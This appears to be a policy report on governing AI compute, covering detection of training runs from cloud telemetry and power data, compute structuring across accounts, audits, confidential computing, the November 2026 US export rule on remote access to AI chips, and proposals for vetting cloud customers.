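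Their experiments were also tiny compared with frontier training runs. The 1,404 runs averaged five minutes each and used about 117 chip-hours in total. Detection might well be easier with 20,000 chips, which have to communicate constantly and would supply months of readings, but nobody has published such a test. A long job would also produce many false alarms. Five months contain more than 400,000 half-minute periods, so at a 3.06% error rate the classifier would wrongly flag an inference job on one chip over 12,000 times. The provider would therefore have to judge the pattern over days or weeks.

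The results also assume that nobody has tampered with the readings, which is reasonable when the customer controls only its own software and the provider controls the rest of the machine. A customer that rents whole machines and installs its own operating system has more power to interfere. Scher and Thiergart (2024) judged in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that classifying jobs from signals such as power draw would probably be difficult against a well-resourced government. The telemetry study suggests their view is somewhat pessimistic for ordinary cloud customers, but it does not settle the question for governments, which might be able to alter the readings.

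### Electricity as a check on the readings

Customers do not control the power meter on a building's supply. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, investigated whether such a meter alone could detect training. They considered its use by an inspector who does not trust the data centre's operator, but a provider could use the same equipment.

Each step of a large training run has a busy phase, when the chips calculate, and a quieter one, when they exchange results. The building's power draw therefore rises and falls about once a second. The timing drifts because each step lasts until the slowest chip finishes, and chips can slow down when they overheat or develop faults. Kimpson and colleagues therefore borrowed a technique from passive sonar that can follow a tone as its pitch changes.

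In simulations, the technique detected at least 96% of undisguised runs from five minutes of readings, with a 1% false-alarm rate. The meter needed to take only two readings a second. Kimpson and colleagues describe earlier work in which Gargiulo and Kulp reached 97% accuracy by clamping a much faster probe around an individual chip's power cables, a method that would be laborious to use across a large data centre.

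Only one of the eight disguises that Kimpson and colleagues tried worked against the technique, hiding training in up to 73% of the five-minute periods. Over a full day, the technique still caught at least 87% of the runs that used this disguise, and it wrongly flagged 0.1% of innocent runs.

In small training experiments, that disguise also raised the compute needed to reach the same result by 93% to 267%. If the increase were similar at the frontier, the 70-million-chip-hour run would need between 134 million and 255 million chip-hours. On 20,000 chips, it would take roughly nine to 18 months instead of five, and the rent would rise in proportion.

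All the power readings in the study came from a mathematical model of a data centre, so the detection rates are provisional until someone repeats the test on a real one. The method works by detecting a regular cycle, which other software can also produce. A provider could use it to check the chips' own readings, but it would be weak evidence by itself.

### Splitting a run to stay under a threshold

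Egan and Heim (2023) warned in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* that AI developers might split a training run across accounts or providers so that each part stays below a reporting threshold. This compute structuring resembles what banks call structuring, where a customer with $50,000 in cash might make six deposits of under $10,000 so that none triggers a report.

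A developer can split a run in time, moving the partly trained model from one account to the next, or run the parts side by side. Splitting in time is simpler because the training hardly changes. Parts that run side by side have to exchange updates, or they will become separate models.

Seferis and Fist, who first presented their argument in 2025, think providers could detect both kinds. Their method compares each job with thresholds for total compute, rate of computation and the speed of connections between machines. It classifies a job as training if it exceeds all three thresholds, and as potential training if it exceeds any of them. They suggest setting the total compute threshold for a single job at around 10²⁴ FLOP when the legal threshold is 10²⁶, so that the jobs that make up a larger run still exceed it.

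The method then adds up each customer's training and potential training jobs that followed one another, or that ran at the same time while exchanging a lot of data. A combined total or rate of computation above the legal threshold triggers an inspection of the customer. Disguising a job is supposed to help little, because a customer can add fake activity but can't remove the computation that training requires.

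Suppose a developer uses thirty accounts with 700 H100s each for five months. Each account is below the capacity limit of 758 chips and performs about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, far less than 10²⁶. But each exceeds the lower threshold of 10²⁴, so all thirty would be included in the sum, which comes to slightly more than 10²⁶.

This works only if somebody can see all thirty accounts. Seferis and Fist assume that providers will share information about large jobs with each other or report them to a central body, perhaps using coded identifiers in place of customers' names. They acknowledge that this happens only partially now and that getting countries to cooperate would be the main obstacle. They also assume that fewer than ten providers can support frontier training. Epoch AI's estimates cast some doubt on that figure, since the companies outside the top five together own more than four million H100-equivalents,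 over 200 times as many as the thirty accounts use.

Sharing would still fail if the providers did not know that the accounts had a common owner. The method adds up each customer's jobs, so thirty shell companies would look like thirty customers. Seferis and Fist expect know-your-customer checks to solve this. But researchers posing as clients easily found firms willing to sell anonymous companies, so a provider would need more than a name, an address and a credit card to be confident that it knew who owned an account.

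The time limit in their argument is more persuasive. They assume that a developer wants its model within about 18 months, and they count monitoring as a success if it forces the developer to spread the work over three years or more, because the model would be behind the frontier by then. Monitoring can therefore be worthwhile even if it only makes a secret run take too long to matter.

Newer training methods could undermine the part of the argument that depends on data traffic. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) describes INTELLECT-1, a model trained over the internet at separate sites that synchronised only once every 38 minutes. It concludes that such methods make parallel structuring significantly more feasible, but expresses uncertainty about how likely anyone is to try it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that large training runs could become much harder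 to detect physically within a decade if these methods keep scaling up.

Seferis and Fist reply that even if traffic were cut a thousandfold, training a frontier model would still produce a noticeable amount. A rough calculation supports them. At two bytes per parameter, one uncompressed set of updates for a trillion-parameter model is two terabytes. A site that sent one every 38 minutes for five months would send about 11,000 terabytes, and providers already meter the data that leaves their clusters. But Seferis and Fist concede that their method would fail if the parts of a frontier model could be trained almost independently and combined only at the end. Researchers have done this with small models, but it is unclear whether it works at the frontier.

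Money may be easier to trace than data. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, 70 million chip-hours would cost $140 million. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) argues that financial and procurement investigations are well suited to uncovering hidden training because someone has to pay for the compute. Shell companies can disguise the payer, but thirty new firms that each spend nearly $5 million on similar chips over the same five months might attract attention.

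### What a compute audit would record

Avellar and Grunewald propose using these records for regular audits. In a "compute provisioning audit", a cloud provider would collect each customer's allocation logs, billing records and usage measurements and link them to a unique identifier. It would calculate the customer's total FLOP with the formula above, using a default utilisation where it had no measurement. It would then compare the sum of all jobs with the chip-hours it had billed to check for missing entries.

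The provider would send the results twice a year to accredited auditors or to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the agency that administers US export controls. BIS does not yet accredit auditors, and nobody uses such audits for export control. Avellar and Grunewald rate the audits' likely effectiveness as medium. They suggest confining audits to customers above some level of use in high-risk countries, because the records reveal a lot about a customer's business.

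Because the reports come only twice a year, the customer with 20,000 chips could begin its run just after one report and finish before the next. The audit would then help investigators establish what had happened, but it would not stop the run. A reseller would create another gap, as an omnibus account does, because the provider's logs would attribute all the compute to the reseller.

For the audits to work, providers would also need a way to combine their figures, since a customer could otherwise split its work among several providers. Avellar and Grunewald point to the arrangements that let US financial firms share information about suspected crime. Their audit counts a customer's compute across all its jobs, which makes it harder to evade than a rule applied to each job separately.

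Scher and Thiergart describe a related use of such records, in which an operator shows that it had too few chips left over for a forbidden run. If a customer had rented 70 million chip-hours and could account convincingly for 63 million, the remaining 7 million would allow a run of at most about 10²⁵ FLOP. The difficulty is making the account convincing. They suggest, among other things, that an inspector rerun part of a declared job on trusted machines and compare the results, but this would require access to the customer's code and data.

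### Confidential computing

Some customers want technical protection from their provider as well as a contractual promise. Confidential computing keeps their code and data in a "trusted execution environment", a protected area of a chip that even the machine's owner cannot access. Nvidia's H100 has one, as do recent data-centre processors from AMD and Intel.

This narrows what a provider can learn. Its staff might no longer be able to inspect a machine's memory, even if a court ordered them to or the provider's terms allowed it in an emergency. Depending on the configuration, the provider may also lose some of the more detailed readings from the chip. It would still know how many chips the customer had, how long it used them, how much electricity they drew and how much data crossed the network, because it measures these outside the protected area.

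The same technology could let a customer prove selected facts without revealing anything else. The chip can produce a signed statement, called an attestation, about the code it has loaded. Heim and colleagues suggest that a developer might use attestations to prove to a provider or regulator that it ran a particular safety test or left a particular dataset out of training.

Such proofs would be considerably better than having to either trust a customer or read its files. But Heim and colleagues noted in 2024 that nobody had fully validated these techniques in commercial use, and that proofs about training were less developed than proofs about finished models. Scher and Thiergart add that existing AI chips may not be secure enough to withstand a determined government. An attestation also verifies only the claim that somebody thought to check, so proof that a developer left out one dataset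 reveals little about the data it used instead.

### What the model is for

If two developers trained the same model design, one on English text and the other on DNA and protein sequences, a provider might be unable to tell the runs apart from their power readings, network readings or invoices. Yet the 2023 executive order had special reporting rules for models trained mainly on biological sequences, which a provider could not have applied from its own records.

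Even reliable proof of what was in the training data would not establish a run's purpose, since a model trained on protein sequences might help one user design antibodies and another design a toxin. The size of a run is also a poor guide to danger in some of the worst cases. Avellar and Grunewald caution that developing weapons of mass destruction may not require an exceptional amount of compute. Seferis and Fist raise a similar problem with models that anyone can download, because researchers have shown that removing their safety training can be quick and cheap. Such jobs would fall far below the thresholds that make monitoring manageable, so a provider would have no reason to examine them.

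A provider can ask what a model is for and check whether the answer is plausible. Avellar and Grunewald suggest comparing a customer's declared use with company registers, accounts and other evidence of its business. They rate this check as low in effectiveness because a capable organisation could set up or buy a company in a suitable line of work. A registered drug developer with real scientists could declare that it was designing antibodies, and its chip count, power readings and network traffic would be consistent with that even if it were designing something else.

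## What do export controls require of cloud providers and their suppliers?

Export controls come closer than any other part of US law to making cloud providers vet their customers. Since 19 November 2026, anyone supplying advanced AI chips to a data centre abroad has had to find out whether the data centre rents much computing power to companies from China and other restricted countries. The data centre's operator may need a licence to serve them. These requirements usually depend on where the customer's parent company has its headquarters, and hardly at all on why the customer is training a model.

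US export regulations cover advanced chips made abroad with US technology, even after a foreign manufacturer has built them into a server, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can therefore impose duties on a Finnish company that runs Nvidia chips in Helsinki for European customers.

### From exempt service to controlled use

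In January 2009 BIS advised that renting out computing power was not an export, and it reaffirmed that advice in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS reasoned that the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user", as quoted in WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). On this view, a Chinese company that rented chips in Singapore received the results of calculations but no goods.

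The question became more important after the United States restricted sales of AI chips to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), in effect from November 2023, extended the restrictions to chips sent to other countries "for an entity" with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China or another restricted country. A Chinese company could no longer avoid the restrictions by having a Malaysian subsidiary buy the chips. But the rule did not expressly mention renting, and many companies assumed it remained legal. According to National Law Review (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became some of the largest importers of AI chips, as operators there built data centres to serve Chinese customers.

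The Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule*, issued under President Biden in January 2025, would have introduced worldwide licensing. It would also have added a warning for IaaS providers to the bureau's list of red flags, which are circumstances that oblige a firm to inquire before going ahead. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

BIS issued guidance on AI training at the same time. It warned that a supplier could need a licence to supply chips to a foreign IaaS provider if it knew that the provider would use them to train models for companies from restricted countries, and that the models would be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The requirement depended on a model's purpose, which a chip supplier could seldom discover.

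In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made it easier to sell some chips to China itself. The bureau would consider licence applications case by case for chips below 21,000 TPP, its measure of computing power. That includes Nvidia's H200 (15,832) but not its B200 (36,000). As a condition, the company receiving the chips must rigorously vet its own customers to prevent unauthorised remote access.

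Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) reported in February that the US government had imposed many of the Diffusion Rule's know-your-customer (KYC) requirements on individual data-centre projects, through agreements with particular countries or conditions set case by case.

### Who needs a licence

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) made rented computing power a general concern of export law. It is an interim final rule, so companies must comply with it while BIS collects comments, which are due in January 2027. The rule uses the term "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" because an executive order requires that term.

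The central provision, section 744.24 of the export regulations, requires a supplier to have a licence to send advanced chips or servers to a foreign data centre if the supplier has "knowledge" that the data centre provides, or will provide, more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP to or for restricted companies. Knowledge includes awareness of a high probability that this is the case.

A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or in one of about two dozen countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. A Chinese company's Singapore subsidiary is therefore restricted even if it has its own offices, managers and bank account there. BIS will decide licence applications case by case, and the regulations' usual exceptions do not apply.

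The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who later rents them. BIS considers chips more likely to be diverted from these countries than from most others. A recipient with its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States is exempt, but the supplier must report these shipments to BIS every month.

### What 12 million TPP amounts to

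Total processing performance multiplies a chip's peak rate, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. For an H100 working on 16-bit numbers:

989.5 × 16 ≈ 15,832 TPP

The result is the same for 8-bit numbers, because the chip performs twice as many operations on half as many bits. A provider can therefore calculate aggregate TPP from its inventory alone, whereas to estimate FLOP it would need to know what precision the customer uses. National Law Review worked out how much hardware exceeds the threshold.

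| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed 12,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Rack of 72 B200s | 2,592,000 | 5 racks |

At $2 per chip-hour, 758 H100s would cost about $13 million a year, which would be a significant expense for a university but might not be for a large company. The customer with 20,000 H100s has about 317 million TPP, 26 times the threshold. The Diffusion Rule would have allowed a customer 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, more than twice the threshold, although it counted chips shipped rather than computing power rented.

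The threshold applies to inference as well as training. This appears deliberate, because BIS justifies the rule by citing the military and intelligence uses of both training and running advanced models.

The rule adds up capacity across "linked data centers", so an operator cannot avoid the threshold by dividing the chips among several buildings. Linked data centers share resources, balance workloads and replicate data so that they operate as a whole, and a digital connection is enough to link them. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) suggests that operators consider keeping the computing power for restricted companies separate from the rest.

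Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) finds that the rule does not clearly resolve whether an operator has to add together different customers' TPP. For example, three unrelated Chinese companies that each rent 300 H100s have about 4.7 million TPP apiece and 14.2 million between them. A cautious operator will probably add them up, because the regulation refers to providing access to "companies" in the plural.

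The rule is harder to apply when one customer uses many providers. A Chinese company could stay under the threshold at each of thirty unconnected operators. If it ran one training job across all of them, BIS might argue that the customer's software had linked the data centres, but the operators might not know that the others were involved.

### The customer's customer

An operator must also consider who benefits from the computing power its direct customers rent, because the restriction covers access "to or for" a restricted company. In the introduction to the rule, BIS explains that this includes access by a customer from an unrestricted country that trains or helps train models for a restricted company, or provides models to one.

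Suppose a Japanese software firm rents 2,000 H100s in Finland to build a translation model for a Chinese retailer. The data centre's contract, invoices and ownership checks would all show a Japanese customer. But if the data centre's chip supplier has reason to know that the model is for the Chinese retailer, the supplier may need a licence for its next shipment to the data centre.

The last part of BIS's explanation could apply broadly. If the Japanese firm trained the model for itself and later sold the Chinese retailer access, the firm would be providing a model to a restricted company. Someone would then have to decide how much of the firm's computing power counted towards the threshold, because the chips serving the retailer might be few, while the training run could have used all 2,000.

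Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warns that existing contracts may not entitle an operator to the information it needs. The operator may have to renegotiate with its customers, who may in turn have to change the terms they offer their own customers. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) recommends that customers state their uses, including any model training, and agree not to resell to restricted companies. It also advises operators to secure the right to audit and to suspend or terminate service. Custodians developed a similar chain of contractual promises after the Clearstream settlement, but here a misleading answer can affect a chip supplier further up the chain.

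### Why a chip seller needs the data centre's records

Under Note 3 to section 744.24, a supplier that wants to show it lacked knowledge must obtain information about the foreign data centre's KYC checks and be able to give it to BIS. The information must cover whether people or companies in the restricted countries directly or indirectly own or control any of the data centre's customers.

This is broader than the licensing test, which depends on headquarters. A Singapore-based company with no parent and a 15% investor from Hong Kong might not be restricted, but the checks should still cover the investor's stake. The passage on ownership that National Law Review quotes sets no minimum percentage, whereas US banks had a 25% threshold for identifying a company's owners. BIS wants to stop restricted companies from escaping the rule through restructurings and spin-offs. Holland & Knight's *Controls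 In The Cloud* (2026) describes the note as an expansive reading of who counts as a parent, because it covers control as well as ownership.

If the data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, this is a red flag under Note 3. The supplier is then presumed to know of the forbidden use unless it resolves the matter before going ahead.

Suppose a server maker wants to sell 2,000 H100s to a data centre in Finland that has six large customers. The data centre produces ownership records for five of them. The sixth is a reseller that will not name its clients because its contracts with them are confidential. The server maker has no evidence that any client is Chinese, but it cannot safely proceed on that basis. It could ask the reseller for the names or at least convincing proof that none of the clients is restricted, apply for a licence, or abandon the sale. The data centre might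 offer to limit the reseller to 700 chips, but it is uncertain whether BIS would accept that.

The presumption weakens a seller's incentive to avoid asking about a data centre's customers. Without it, a seller that never asked would have less evidence against it than one that asked and got a worrying answer. The presumption puts a seller that has no answers at legal risk too. This requirement goes further than the rules for correspondent banking, under which a bank ordinarily need not vet its client bank's customers.

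The arrangement also gives BIS practical leverage over data centres in Finland or Japan, which it has few means of inspecting. Their operators need new chips every few years and only a few companies make them, so an operator that won't disclose its checks may find no supplier.

Record checks are vulnerable because the data centre operator and the supplier both want the sale to go through, so both benefit if the records look clean. A supplier reviewing ownership charts cannot easily tell whether one of the companies is a shell. Incorporation agents readily sold anonymous companies to researchers, so a determined customer could probably obtain presentable documents. The supplier should still question a large order from a new company with no known business, and BIS could later ask why it had not.

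### Changes after delivery

A data centre's customers can change after the chips arrive. The rule treats a switch from a permitted use to a forbidden one as a "transfer (in-country)", which needs a licence even though the chips have not moved. If the Finnish data centre installs 2,000 chips for a Nordic bank and wants to rent them to a Chinese company two years later, it must first get BIS's permission. This also applies to an operator that bought the chips second-hand and had no part in importing them.

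American cloud companies have the same duty at their foreign sites. According to WilmerHale, the rule has no exception for data centres run by US-headquartered companies. Operators also cannot rely on the regulations' usual exemption for foreign-made products with a small share of US parts. If a Taiwanese server contains controlled US chips and someone in the supply chain knows that the chips are going to a forbidden use, the server needs a licence as well.

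Suppliers have to tell recipients about these duties. For each unlicensed shipment of covered chips since 19 November 2026, the supplier must notify the recipient of three things, according to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026):

- using the chips at a data centre to provide more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP to or for restricted companies requires BIS's authorisation;
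- the recipient must obtain that authorisation if it changes the chips' use in this way;
- the recipient must follow BIS's KYC guidance.

The supplier must keep a record of the notice. An operator that has received one would struggle to claim later that it didn't know about the restriction, so the notice could help BIS in an enforcement case. Providing the notice takes the supplier almost no effort, but it doesn't help the operator find out who its customers are.

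BIS can also tell an individual company by letter that specified items need a licence for certain recipients or destinations. An intelligence agency may know that a customer is a front for a military laboratory when the data centre operator cannot find out. A letter naming the customer would then be more useful than another ownership questionnaire.

### The deadline for existing customers

Data centres that were already providing a "significant volume of compute power" to restricted companies before 19 November 2026 have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer emphasises that the operator must have the licence by then, so an application still pending with BIS would not be enough.

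The rule does not define "significant" for this purpose. BIS appears to have the 12 million threshold in mind, but an operator providing 10 million TPP can't be certain it is safe. Operators that miss the deadline "face future export restrictions". For a company that rents out AI chips, losing access to the next generation of chips might be worse than a fine.

A customer could also lose access to its chips partway through a training run. A developer that began a five-month run on 1 November with 20,000 chips in Finland would have finished about 70% of it by the deadline. If the developer were a restricted company and BIS had not issued a licence, it would have to stop or move the partly trained model elsewhere. The data centre's operator might face a dispute over whether its contract allowed it to end the service.

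### The exception for recommender systems

Section 744.24 makes one exception that depends on what the customer is doing. No licence is needed if the data centre provides computing power only for "commercial recommender systems", which rank, filter or suggest products, services or content, for example in online shops and on social media. BIS does not consider these systems a comparable threat to national security.

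The exception applies only if the system was designed exclusively for such tasks and the customer uses it for nothing else. A system that generates new text, images, audio, video or software does not qualify, and neither does one that incorporates a model able to do so. An online shop that adds a chatbot to its recommendation system on the same chips would lose the exception. Anyone relying on the exception must report to BIS the restricted company's name, the aggregate TPP and the checks performed.

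Those checks would be difficult for a provider that can't see the customer's software. The available classifiers can distinguish training from inference, but Rahman and Tajdari did not test whether theirs could tell a recommender from a chatbot, both of which may have to answer millions of short requests a day. A provider could examine the customer's business and require a written declaration, but it would probably need access to the system itself to confirm exclusive use.

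Katten notes that the rule's introduction conflicts with the regulation on data centres serving recommender systems. The introduction allows them to continue for 90 days but then requires a licence, while the regulation exempts them. Katten advises companies to confirm that the exception is available before relying on it.

### Did the older rule already cover rentals?

BIS maintains that some rentals have needed a licence since 2023. According to the new rule's introduction, the phrase "for an entity" has always covered chips for a data centre whose exclusive or primary remote user was a restricted company. BIS defines primary use as more than 50% of the data centre's total computing power, and also includes cases in which the restricted company bought the chips, directly or indirectly.

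On this reading, the old control depends on the customer's share of a data centre and the new one on the absolute amount of computing power, so they can give different results for the same customer. In the table below, a restricted company rents some of a foreign data centre's H100s.

| H100s rented by the restricted company | Share of the data centre | Aggregate TPP | 2023 control, as BIS reads it | New control |
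|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 of 20,000 | 2.5% | 7.9 million | No | No |
| 600 of 1,000 | 60% | 9.5 million | Yes | No |
| 2,000 of 20,000 | 10% | 31.7 million | No | Yes |
| 15,000 of 20,000 | 75% | 237 million | Yes | Yes |

The wording of the 2023 rule partly supports BIS. If a Malaysian company built a data centre for a single Chinese customer, one would naturally describe the chips as "for" that customer. But the rule did not expressly mention rented computing power, and BIS had advised since 2009 that providing it was outside the regulations. A company relying on that advice had no obvious reason to calculate whether a customer's share was 49% or 51%. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past deployments contestable, and National Law Review treats them as a retroactive prohibition.

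BIS has told companies in violation of the older control that they should voluntarily disclose the violation. Disclosure might lead to more lenient treatment, but it would also concede an interpretation that no court has tested. Katten recommends consulting a lawyer before disclosing.

### Does BIS have the authority?

WilmerHale questions whether the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has the statutory power to impose every part of the new rule. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the agency regulate exports, re-exports and transfers of goods, software and technology, but a foreign data centre that rents out its chips is supplying a service.

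BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to let the government restrict foreign adversaries' access to technology through cloud computing. A company challenging the rule could reasonably ask why BIS had supported the bill if it already had that power. The bill had some support from both parties but had not become law when WilmerHale wrote on 18 November 2026. If Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

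BIS would probably answer that it is still regulating chips. Export law has long restricted goods according to how the buyer will use them, and the regulations already count a change in an item's end use within a foreign country as a transfer. This argument is fairly strong where a supplier is about to ship new chips to a data centre that serves Chinese companies, because the supplier is exporting goods and BIS has attached a condition to the export.

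The argument is weaker when an operator already owns the chips and only accepts a new customer, though the use of the chips does at least change. The 90-day requirement is even harder to defend, because a data centre that has served the same Chinese company since 2024 has shipped and changed nothing since the rule took effect. WilmerHale observes that BIS does not identify which existing prohibition the licence would lift. BIS may be relying mainly on its power to withhold future chips, which would explain why the text includes a threat of future export restrictions.

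The rule is unsafe to ignore despite the uncertainty. A company that challenged it would risk its supply of chips, and the large American suppliers have little reason to take that risk for a foreign data centre.

### Nationality and danger

BIS wants to keep computing power away from people who might use it for weapons, cyber-espionage or disinformation. It uses the customer's nationality as a proxy for these risks because nationality is much easier to check, for example by looking up a parent company's headquarters in a company register.

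Checking who owns a customer is a poor substitute for knowing its purpose in individual cases. A Chinese carmaker that rents 800 H100s in Finland to simulate crashes is over the threshold, so its provider and chip supplier have to consider whether they need a licence. A Swiss start-up with no restricted owners or clients could rent 20,000 of the same chips to train a model on dangerous pathogens, and section 744.24 would require no licence. The provider's ownership checks would not reveal what the start-up was training.

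That may be an acceptable compromise for a government mainly concerned with China's military. The carmaker can apply for a licence, and BIS can consider its actual business when deciding. The Swiss start-up doesn't need a licence, so BIS would have no occasion to review its plans.

The rule also does not cover data centres in the United States, because chips installed there have not left the country and a change of use counts as a transfer only if it happens in a foreign country. National Law Review concludes that the rule does not, by its terms, reach computing power rented from a US facility. For example, a provider that needs a licence to rent 758 H100s in Finland to a Chinese company could rent it 20,000 in Virginia, and section 744.24 would not require either of them to get a licence.

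## What have proposals for vetting frontier compute customers asked for?

The November 2026 export rule does not cover computing power rented from data centres in the United States. Earlier proposals would have covered it and required providers to vet customers themselves. Researchers made two of them, Egan and Heim's *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* and a later plan by Heim and colleagues. The others were a federal rule proposed by the Department of Commerce, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), and SB 1047, a bill that California's legislature passed in 2024.

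| Proposal | Customers covered | What triggers the duty | What the provider asks | What it reports | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egan and Heim | US and foreign | Total compute near that of the leading models | Owners, directors, purpose, subtenants | Customers that match a "high-risk" profile | Academic proposal |
| Heim and colleagues | US and foreign | Compute at the frontier | Identity, type of job, some properties of the model | Very large training runs | Academic proposal |
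| Department of Commerce | Foreign, including through resellers | Opening any account; for reports, knowledge of certain training runs | Identity, owners, payment, contact details | Large models that could aid cyberattacks | Still a proposal in March 2025 |
| SB 1047 | US and foreign | Enough compute to train a model the bill covers | Identity, payment, business purpose | Records, if the state attorney general requests them | Vetoed in September 2024 |

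### Vetting above a compute threshold

Egan and Heim propose full vetting once a customer's total compute reaches roughly the amount used to train the leading models of the day (in 2023, GPT-4 or Anthropic's Claude 2). They cite an estimate that GPT-4 cost $50 million to train, so a customer near that threshold could afford to comply.

A customer's total grows as it works, so Egan and Heim suggest warnings at levels such as 50% and 80% of the threshold. A customer that reached the threshold without completing the checks would lose access. OpenAI never published GPT-4's training compute, but outside estimates put it near 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The customer with 20,000 H100s would get there quickly:

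20,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second

2 × 10²⁵ ÷ (8 × 10¹⁸) = 2.5 × 10⁶ seconds ≈ 29 days

The first warning would come after about two weeks and the second after 23 days. Six days is not long to trace a company's owners through several countries. Egan and Heim expect providers to know much sooner in practice, because customers who want thousands of connected chips have to ask in advance and negotiate with sales staff. They also expect few borderline cases, since most customers use either far less compute than the threshold or far more. That seems right for honest customers, but someone trying to avoid the checks would aim to stay just below the threshold.

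The total also includes compute used for experiments. Egan and Heim note that developing a model can take two to four times the compute of the training run, so a company could cross the threshold while developing a model whose training run uses only a quarter of that amount. This error is tolerable because a harmless company would only have to do some paperwork.

The proposed questions follow those that banks ask. A company would provide proof of incorporation, a tax number, and lists of its directors, senior managers and board members. Its beneficial owners would give their dates of birth, nationalities, home addresses and identity numbers. The company would also explain in general terms why it wanted the compute, and the provider would look into anyone to whom the company sublet the chips. The provider would then watch for changes, such as usage that looked like training when the customer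 had said it was running a finished model.

Egan and Heim would have providers report a customer to the government only if it matched a high-risk profile. The government would define the profile, but they suggest some signs:

- the customer is on a US sanctions or export blacklist;
- its funding has no clear source;
- its owners, board, internet addresses or data traffic link it strongly to a country of concern;
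- it wants much more compute than developers typically use for the most advanced models.

The fourth sign would flag every developer that tried to move well ahead of its rivals, including OpenAI. Egan and Heim may intend this, since they want the government to have early warning of sudden advances. The third sign is more troubling because one of their indicators is a senior manager's current affiliation with a research institution in a country of concern. A start-up could end up on the government's list because its chief scientist holds a visiting post in Beijing.

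Egan and Heim use the history of banking regulation to argue that reporting duties need enforcement. Regulators did not enforce the reporting duties in the Bank Secrecy Act from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. Reports rose sharply after a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985. Egan and Heim therefore propose giving a new unit in the Department of Commerce the power to fine providers and to order them to stop serving a customer. They also suggest rewards for employees who report violations.

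Egan and Heim cite Microsoft's 2023 report *Governing AI: A Blueprint for the Future* as a call for KYC checks on advanced AI, and suggest that the company could help persuade governments abroad. Microsoft's support is evidence that a large provider thinks such checks are workable. But Microsoft already negotiates with its biggest customers individually and has a large compliance staff, so the checks would cost it less, relative to its size, than a young neocloud. Egan and Heim also warn that regulators would need outside experts to avoid depending on the industry for their understanding of it.

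### Enforcing rules that do not exist yet

Heim and colleagues would also have providers check whether the AI models themselves follow the rules, and enforce those rules. They argue that governments otherwise rely on developers' reports on their own work, which developers may have a growing incentive to obscure. If a developer reported a training run of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP but its provider had billed it for five times as much compute, a regulator would know to ask about the difference. The developer might have a good explanation, such as a long series of failed experiments.

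Heim and colleagues suggest that a provider could enforce rules by, for example, refusing compute to a developer without a licence, declining to run an unlicensed model, or disabling a system that spread like a computer worm. The first two would need a licensing system for AI developers, which the United States does not have. A custodian can turn away sanctioned clients because the government publishes their names, but cloud providers have no equivalent list of forbidden models, and letting each provider write its own would be unwise.

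Verification is more practical in the short term. A provider could confirm that a customer above a compute threshold had made any reports the law required, without judging the model. Heim and colleagues treat the 2023 executive order on AI as a first step because it planned record-keeping duties for providers with foreign customers. They would extend these duties to domestic frontier customers, since an American company could also build a dangerous model.

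### Identifying foreign customers

The federal proposal grew out of an older concern about hackers. President Trump signed Executive Order 13984 on 19 January 2021 in response to foreign attackers who rented American servers, used them briefly and moved on before investigators could identify them. President Biden's Order 14110 of October 2023 added duties concerning AI training and foreign resellers. The Department of Commerce combined the two in the rule it proposed on 29 January 2024.

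Every US provider of infrastructure as a service would have needed a written "customer identification program". Before opening an account for a foreign customer, it would have had to collect and verify:

- the customer's name, address, email address and telephone number;
- the means and source of payment;
- the names of its beneficial owners, defined as anyone with substantial control or at least 25% of the company.

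The provider would also have logged the IP addresses from which the customer used the account, and kept the records for at least two years after the account was closed or last used. The requirements would have applied to any amount of compute, including free trials.

A provider could stop checking once it had established that a customer and all its beneficial owners were US persons. The customer with 20,000 chips would have been exempt if it was a Delaware company with American owners. If a Canadian living in Toronto owned 30% of it, the provider would have had to verify the Canadian's identity.

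The US provider would have had to ensure that its foreign resellers had identification programmes of their own. If it knew that a reseller had failed to correct its shortcomings, it would have had to end the relationship within 30 days. This resembles correspondent banking, except that a foreign cloud reseller usually has no supervisor in its home country to inspect its vetting. The US provider would have had to do part of a supervisor's job, including sending the Department a yearly certification for each reseller.

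### False identities, costs and lost customers

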